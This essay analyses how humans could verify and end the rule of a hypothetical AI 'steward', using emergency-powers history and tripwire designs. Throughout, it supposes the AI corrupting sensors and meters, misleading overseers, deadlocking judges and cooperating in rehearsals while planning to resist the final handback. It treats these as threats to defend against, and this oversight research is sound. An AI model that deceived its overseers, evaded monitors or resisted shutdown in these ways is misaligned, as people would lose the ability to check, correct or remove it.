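At some point, a human has to look at the evidence and understand it. But the better the steward does a job, the less reason people have to keep practising it. Reviewing the steward's work doesn't give them practice at doing calculations from scratch, which makes it easier to judge similar ones. The loss of skill is easy to miss, even for the reviewers themselves, because their comments can sound competent for years.

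The number of people who can build and calibrate the instruments can also fall quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, their careers last 40 years, and their ages are evenly spread. If nobody trains replacements, 500 will be left after 20 years and none after 40. Goertzel's proposed stewardship would last 200 years, the length of five such careers.

The AES result gives some idea of how hard it would be to start learning late. Anthropic's researchers were not cryptographers and spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the result, even though they had textbooks, experts to consult and a model they did not suspect of deceiving them. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that mathematics needs "constant maintenance" by people who classify, unify and compare results, and that we should be careful not to lose this critical culture.

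Trusted colleagues could regularly add errors to the data in secret to test whether the analysts' ability to spot them had declined. By the rule of three, a team that found all of 20 planted errors could be 95 per cent confident only that it missed fewer than about 15 per cent of errors of that kind. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would require finding all of about 300 planted errors. Even then, a steward might use tricks that the colleagues had not thought of.

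Skilled analysts can still be persuaded to abandon a correct result. A research agenda from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2010) noted that nobody had examined human factors in treaty authentication, and raised the question of whether a host country might use distraction or sleight of hand to discredit it. A steward could similarly use arguments to discredit a correct result.

The steward could respond to an unfavorable reading by quickly telling the public, in every language, why the instrument was faulty. But people may be more resistant to this explanation when they know that the steward's role depends on whether the reading is accepted.

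The steward should be allowed to object to the meters, since it may have noticed a real fault, but it should do so before anyone sees the reading. It would have to explain which meters it distrusted and why, and the analysts would publish their figure before it could reply. It could then no longer choose its objections to suit the result, although it could still guess the result from its own sensors.

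### A measuring system that people could run

A minimal human-run system should measure only a few things, using equipment that its operators can take apart and repair. For compute, inspectors could measure the power entering data centres and the heat leaving them, without relying on estimates from orbit. They would need meters that people built before the stewardship began, enough spare parts to last until it ends, and a workshop that could make more. For pandemics, observers could time how quickly human-run health services complete a drill.

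Such a system need not be large. As in the earlier example, 59 random inspections would probably catch a steward that was cheating at 5 per cent of sites, provided the inspectors recognised the cheating. If three groups that distrust one another each made that many inspections a year, and a team of five could visit one site a fortnight, each group would need three teams, making 45 inspectors in all. Analysts, instrument makers and apprentices might bring the total to a few hundred people.

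The public could add cheap sensors. *Public Domain Treaty Compliance Verification in the Digital Age* (Stubbs and Drell, 2013) suggests that ordinary people could help check treaty compliance with smartphones and home sensors. Owners could check the central record for alterations by comparing it with their own copies of the data. In an untrustworthy country, solar-powered sensors could bypass the local internet by sending data straight to a relay satellite. Stubbs and Drell also think that a minority of fake sensors would show up as outliers among the genuine ones.

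These ideas work less well against a steward that makes the phones and runs the satellites. It could corrupt real sensors at the factory instead of planting fake ones, and that might leave too few uncorrupted sensors to outnumber the corrupted ones. People would have to make some of the sensors themselves and carry the data by hand, which is slow but acceptable for a decision they review once a year.

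A much more capable steward would still weaken each link. It could get past the people carrying the code books, even though no amount of intelligence would break the one-time codes. A locked vault keeps out the break-ins its designers imagined, and HAWK's designers had not imagined the symmetry that the AI exploited. The inspectors would therefore be most independent in the early years, when their equipment was new, their experts were still working and the steward had spent little time studying them. They would stay independent longer if the steward could not rapidly increase its own intelligence, a restriction Goertzel proposed for the AI Nanny.

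Independent instruments and observers could make secret cheating so difficult for a steward moderately more capable than people that it would have to obstruct them openly, by turning inspectors away or confiscating their meters. People would then at least know that it had done so. They would have no such warning if the steward could corrupt every link in the system unnoticed, because the falsified readings would look exactly like honest ones.

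## From a signal to the end of stewardship

Even if every instrument correctly shows that the indicator has crossed its threshold, somebody still has to rule that stewardship is over, and the steward has to give up its robots and data centres or lose control of them.

### Who rules that the threshold was met

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, opened *Political Theology* (1922) by claiming that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, meaning an emergency so severe that ordinary law cannot deal with it. No constitution can list every such emergency in advance, so somebody has to decide whether one exists and what to do about it. Whoever can make that decision can suspend the law and therefore holds supreme power, even if the constitution gives it to someone else.

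Schmitt added that the sovereign decides whether conditions are normal. This matters more for ending stewardship, because an AI that decides when the danger has passed also decides how long it rules.

Fixing a threshold in advance is a partial answer, because people make most of the decision before they hand power to the steward and leave only a measurement for later. If stewardship is due to end when a measure falls below 10 per cent, a steward that wants to stay on at 9.7 per cent has to deny that the threshold has been met, which is much harder to defend than a claim that the world is not ready.

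But somebody still has to settle disputes about the reading, such as whether rented chips count towards China's share of the world's compute. Somebody also has to decide what happens in circumstances the drafters did not foresee. Suppose the indicator crosses its threshold a week after doctors discover a new virus spreading in three cities. People could lose their steward in the middle of a pandemic unless somebody is allowed to postpone the handback, and whoever has that power decides when to make an exception to the rule.

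American courts have been considering a similar question. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025), the Trump administration claimed that judges could review how the president responded to an emergency, but not whether the emergency existed. When a government lawyer said the president's tariff powers had limits but courts could not examine them, an appeals judge asked, "If they're not reviewable, how are they limits?"

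*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that courts often treat direct challenges to emergency declarations as political questions that they should not decide. Yet one judge blocked the president from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon, after finding that the stated reasons had no basis in fact. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the president had imposed under emergency powers. The emergency itself remained in effect, and the president renewed it for another year the following month, in a message to Congress reproduced by congress.wiki (2026).

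A tripwire therefore needs a named human body to rule on it, a deadline for the ruling, and a default outcome if the deadline passes. Without the default, a steward could stay in place by keeping the judges deadlocked. Someone still has to make Schmitt's decision, but these rules let people choose who makes it and how much room for judgement remains.

### Four rules for ending stewardship

Stewardship could end when an indicator crosses its threshold, or it could lapse on a fixed date. It could also lapse unless humans vote to renew it, or as soon as independent sensors give conflicting readings or stop sending data.

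| Stewardship ends | What a steward that wants to stay must corrupt | How a false release happens | Who else could abuse the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the indicator crosses its threshold | The reading, or the body that rules on it | The indicator has lost its link with the danger | A rival that can fake a "passed" reading |
| On a fixed date | The people who could extend the term | The danger outlasts the term | Attackers who wait for the date |
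| Unless humans renew it | Enough voters to win every renewal | Voters misjudge the danger or fail to agree | A minority that demands favours for its votes |
| When sensors disagree or fall silent | Nearly all the sensors | Ordinary faults silence too many sensors | Anyone who can break a few sensors |

Under the first rule, if stewardship continues by default, the steward can stay as long as nothing happens. Under the other three, it must do something to stay, such as win a vote or keep the sensors running. This requirement makes those rules harder for the steward to defeat, but it also makes false releases more likely.

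### Using a clock

A date is the hardest of these signals to forge. Anyone can count days, and astronomers can predict solar eclipses centuries ahead, so a village with a printed table of eclipses could correct its own calendar. A steward that wanted to stay would do better to ignore the date or persuade people to extend its term.

But the date can reflect only what people believed about the danger when they chose it. Suppose they thought that, at any point while the danger lasted, it had an even chance of ending within the next 50 years. The chance that it remained after T years would then be 2^(−T/50).

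If a false release is ten times as bad as a false retention, that chance can be at most 9 per cent, and people would have to set the term at 173 years to achieve this. The steward would then stay, on average, about 107 years longer than necessary. If a false release were a thousand times as bad, the term would have to be 498 years.

These figures depend entirely on the original guess. If the danger faded more slowly than guessed, with an even chance of ending in each 100 years, there would be a 30 per cent chance that it remained after 173 years, and no one could tell this from the date. Goertzel's 200-year mandate has the same weakness.

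The Roman Republic used a fixed term to limit emergency rule. A dictator took office to deal with a particular crisis and had to leave within six months, and for centuries dictators did. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Anyone could still tell when six months had passed, but nobody could make these dictators leave, because both commanded armies loyal to them personally.

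A fixed end date is more useful as a backstop. People could set a date when stewardship ends regardless of what an indicator shows, and let the indicator end it earlier. A known date also gives them a reason to train their own officials and engineers in time, but would-be attackers could prepare for the same day.

### Making renewal harder each time

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a renewal rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) points out that a war between states ends with a surrender or treaty that everyone can see, but a "war on terrorism" has no such ending. Even if the authorities caught Osama bin Laden, nobody could be sure whether al-Qaeda had survived or its members had formed new groups.

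Ackerman's proposal makes emergency powers harder to keep the longer they last, so it does not depend on detecting the end of the danger. In a version published in The American Prospect, the president could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of both houses of Congress could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator" and was not attached to the exact figures.

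In a chamber of 500 members, supporters of the emergency would need 251 votes at first and 400 after about six months. By then, 101 opponents could end the emergency. A steward that wanted to stay would have to keep the support of four-fifths of the members, which would be difficult unless it could frighten or persuade nearly everyone.

By the same arithmetic, a false release is very likely if the danger lasts for decades. Fifty years of two-month extensions would require about 300 votes. Even if each vote had a 99 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them passed would be about 5 per cent. Ackerman designed the escalator for terrorist attacks, which cause short-term panic but do not threaten the state's existence. The danger that justifies a steward might cause panic and also threaten the state's existence, and it might last much longer.

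A vote every ten years would require only five renewals in 50 years and, on the same assumption, there would be a 95 per cent chance of passing them all. But people who discovered a serious problem just after a vote would have to put up with it for almost ten years.

However often members vote, they need information to base their votes on, and a steward would willingly supply it. Ackerman's rule could instead be combined with an independent indicator. A simple majority could renew stewardship while the indicator showed that the danger remained, but renewal would need 80 per cent once the indicator crossed the threshold. A faked reading that the danger had passed would then not be enough to dismiss a steward that most people still had good reason to want, and a steward could not stay on after the danger had passed by frightening a bare majority.

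The 101 members who could block renewal might still demand favours in return for their votes. A secret ballot would make such deals harder to enforce, but would also make it harder for the public to hold members to account.

### What happened to American emergencies

The United States has tried yearly expiry of national emergencies for half a century. In 1973, a Senate committee found that four outdated emergencies were still in effect, including one Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933, as Becky Little recounts for the History website. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

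The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* describes three safeguards in the Act. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress could end it at any time without the president's signature, and Congress would meet every six months to consider ending it.

The second safeguard lasted until 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not bypass the president in this way. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now effectively takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019, majorities in both houses voted to end an emergency at the southern border, but the president vetoed the resolution. *National Emergencies Act* (Greene, 2025) counts 16 such resolutions up to February 2025, of which only one became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. The Preamble reports that Congress has basically never held the six-monthly votes.

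Presidents have mostly renewed national emergencies each year instead of letting them expire. They have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis, even though the crisis ended in 1981. In September 2026, the president renewed the post-9/11 emergency for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) describes a day in November 2026 when the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds. The official record for that day included four renewals.

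The number of national emergencies in force has grown. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) counted 30 in February 2019, and its 2021 count was 38. The Preamble reported 48 in about August 2025. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Presidents had renewed 44 of these within the previous year and another three were less than a year old, so at least 47 were in force; the status of a few others is unclear.

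A long list does not prove that the renewals were wrong. Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions, and some of the threats, such as North Korea's weapons, remain. But the emergency over Iraq, declared in 2003, is harder to defend. The government ended its main provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and the president renewed it again in May 2026.

The most relevant case for a termination tripwire may be an Iran emergency from 1995. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends automatically unless the president gives notice in the 90 days before its anniversary. In 2018, the notice came late, and the Brennan Center notes that the emergency "technically lapsed for two months". The law was clear that the emergency had ended, but nobody treated it as over. The president then renewed it, and it is still in effect.

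Expiry seems to work when nobody wants to keep the power. The 2009 swine flu emergency has no recorded renewal or termination, so it presumably lapsed. A steward eager to leave might go as quietly, but removing it wouldn't require a tripwire.

A major flaw in the American rule is that the president holds the powers and also renews them. The president can also affect the conditions that are supposed to justify them. Diamond cites the national energy emergency, which the president declared in 2025 because of insufficient energy production and renewed in January 2026 without further explanation. Meanwhile, the administration was obstructing wind power. Diamond concludes that the emergency's real purpose was to get around environmental laws and promote fossil fuels.

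Some reformers want emergencies to expire by default. According to The Preamble, the ARTICLE ONE Act would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress extended it. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. A June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would end an emergency on the earliest of several dates, including one that Congress or the president could set. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver were still calling for short expiry periods and congressional approval in November 2026.

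Giving the decision to a legislature helps, but it does not guarantee that the AI's powers will return to humans. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency, which its parliament extended six times. The emergency ended two years later, just as a new law made some of its powers part of ordinary law. People could likewise abolish the office of steward but let the AI keep most of its powers under another name. The rule should therefore list the powers that return to humans.

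### When silence ends stewardship

The fourth rule makes the steward's authority depend on people's ability to check on it, not on a measurement of the danger. A steward trying to keep its authority would then have a reason to protect the sensors instead of breaking them.

Suppose nine groups each run a monitoring station, and every month each station reports whether the steward is within its agreed limits. If stewardship continued only while all nine reported compliance, a steward that had broken the limits would have to corrupt all nine stations to stay in place. But a saboteur could end stewardship by silencing one station. Ordinary faults could also end it. If each station independently failed to report in 1 per cent of months, there would be a 66 per cent chance of stewardship ending within the first year because of a missing report.

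| Stations that must report "within limits" | Stations a steward must corrupt to stay | Stations a saboteur must silence to end stewardship |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |

Requiring seven reports would cut the chance of an accidental ending to about 0.1 per cent a year. But with nine stations, the numbers in the last two columns always add up to ten, so any change that makes the steward's job harder makes the saboteur's easier. Making both jobs harder requires more stations that do not share the existing ones' weaknesses. A solar storm that cut off every station at once would end stewardship under any of these rules, possibly during a crisis.

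A 30-day grace period would give engineers time to repair the stations or carry the reports by hand. The steward should not get another 30 days each time a different station fails, or it could stay in power by breaking one station after another.

A steward that wants to leave early could also easily exploit this rule by silencing three stations and blaming the weather. If that is a greater concern than a steward staying too long, silence should trigger an emergency vote instead of an immediate handback.

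### Making the steward leave

Whichever rule people choose, humans have to be able to govern again. If decades of stewardship have left nobody able to run the power grid, people may respond to a ruling that stewardship has ended by simply asking the steward to carry on. The tripwire also has to specify who takes over. Otherwise, several governments could agree that the steward must go and then fight over its data centres, which might be worse than keeping it.

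Humans also need either resources that the steward does not control or a steward that will comply.

Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, shows how to build a default into physical resources. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explains that computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so if the agreement broke down, the two countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. In that case, he wants them to destroy the data centres built since the agreement, which would return the world to roughly where it started.

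People could treat a steward's data centres similarly. The chips might need a fresh code from a human committee every month and stop working without it, or human crews might control the power lines. This would do more than any ruling, because if the humans did nothing, the steward would have to act to keep its power. It would fail if the steward secretly built other chips or its own power stations.

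The threat also has to be credible. If switching off the data centres would stop food deliveries and hospital equipment, the steward could reasonably expect nobody to do it. Keeping a basic human-run food, water and medical system would make the threat more credible, even if it were much less efficient than the steward's. A committee that could switch off the data centres would itself be tempting to capture, so no single group should hold all the codes.

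The alternative is to build a steward that gives up power when told to. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares choosing an AI to hiring a chief executive. A charity's board might worry that a candidate would lie and scheme until the board tried to fire them and "found that it couldn't". Another candidate might always obey the board but still take the charity in the wrong direction, because they have different values or are more willing to take risks. Likewise, a steward that always leaves when ordered to could still be unreliable about most other things.

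A staged handback could also serve as a rehearsal, since it would show whether the steward gave up a service when ordered to. But a steward that planned to resist only the final handback would cooperate in every rehearsal.

### Why not just ask the steward?

A sceptic could object that tripwires are either useless or unnecessary. If the steward will not comply with a triggered tripwire, it will stay in power anyway. If it will comply, it is trustworthy, so people could skip the sensors and ask it whether the danger has passed.

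The first half of this objection is correct when the steward controls everything that people could use to remove it. The second half confuses obedience with good judgement. An obedient steward might sincerely believe that the danger remains because it has misjudged human defences, or because it has never seen the world without its own protection. If an indicator's errors are independent of the steward's, a conclusion on which both agree is much less likely to be wrong than the steward's word alone.

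A steward between the two extremes might be willing to give a misleading answer but not to defy a public ruling, perhaps because its training against open disobedience worked better than its training in honesty, or because humans still control enough of its electricity to make defiance risky. If humans relied on asking such a steward, it could mislead them to stay in power, whereas with an external tripwire it would have to break a clear rule publicly.

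A tripwire can also help people act together. Suppose a steward refuses to leave, and people can remove it only if at least 60 of 100 senior officials stop carrying out its orders on the same day. Each official values success at 1 and expects to lose 4 by joining an attempt that fails, so joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80 per cent. Even if all 100 privately believe that the danger has passed, none will act if each thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that enough others will.

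They lack common knowledge, which would mean that everyone knows the moment has come, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. A published threshold, with a date for action once the indicator crosses it, could provide this in a way that private opinions, however widely shared, could not. An honest steward could also create common knowledge by publicly announcing that its work was done, but in this example the steward refuses to leave.

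This favours an indicator that ordinary officials can understand. If only 30 specialists can follow the calculation, each official has to decide whether to trust the specialists and then guess whether 59 others will trust them too. A steward could then stop the officials from acting by making each of them doubt that the others believed the reading, even without proving it wrong.
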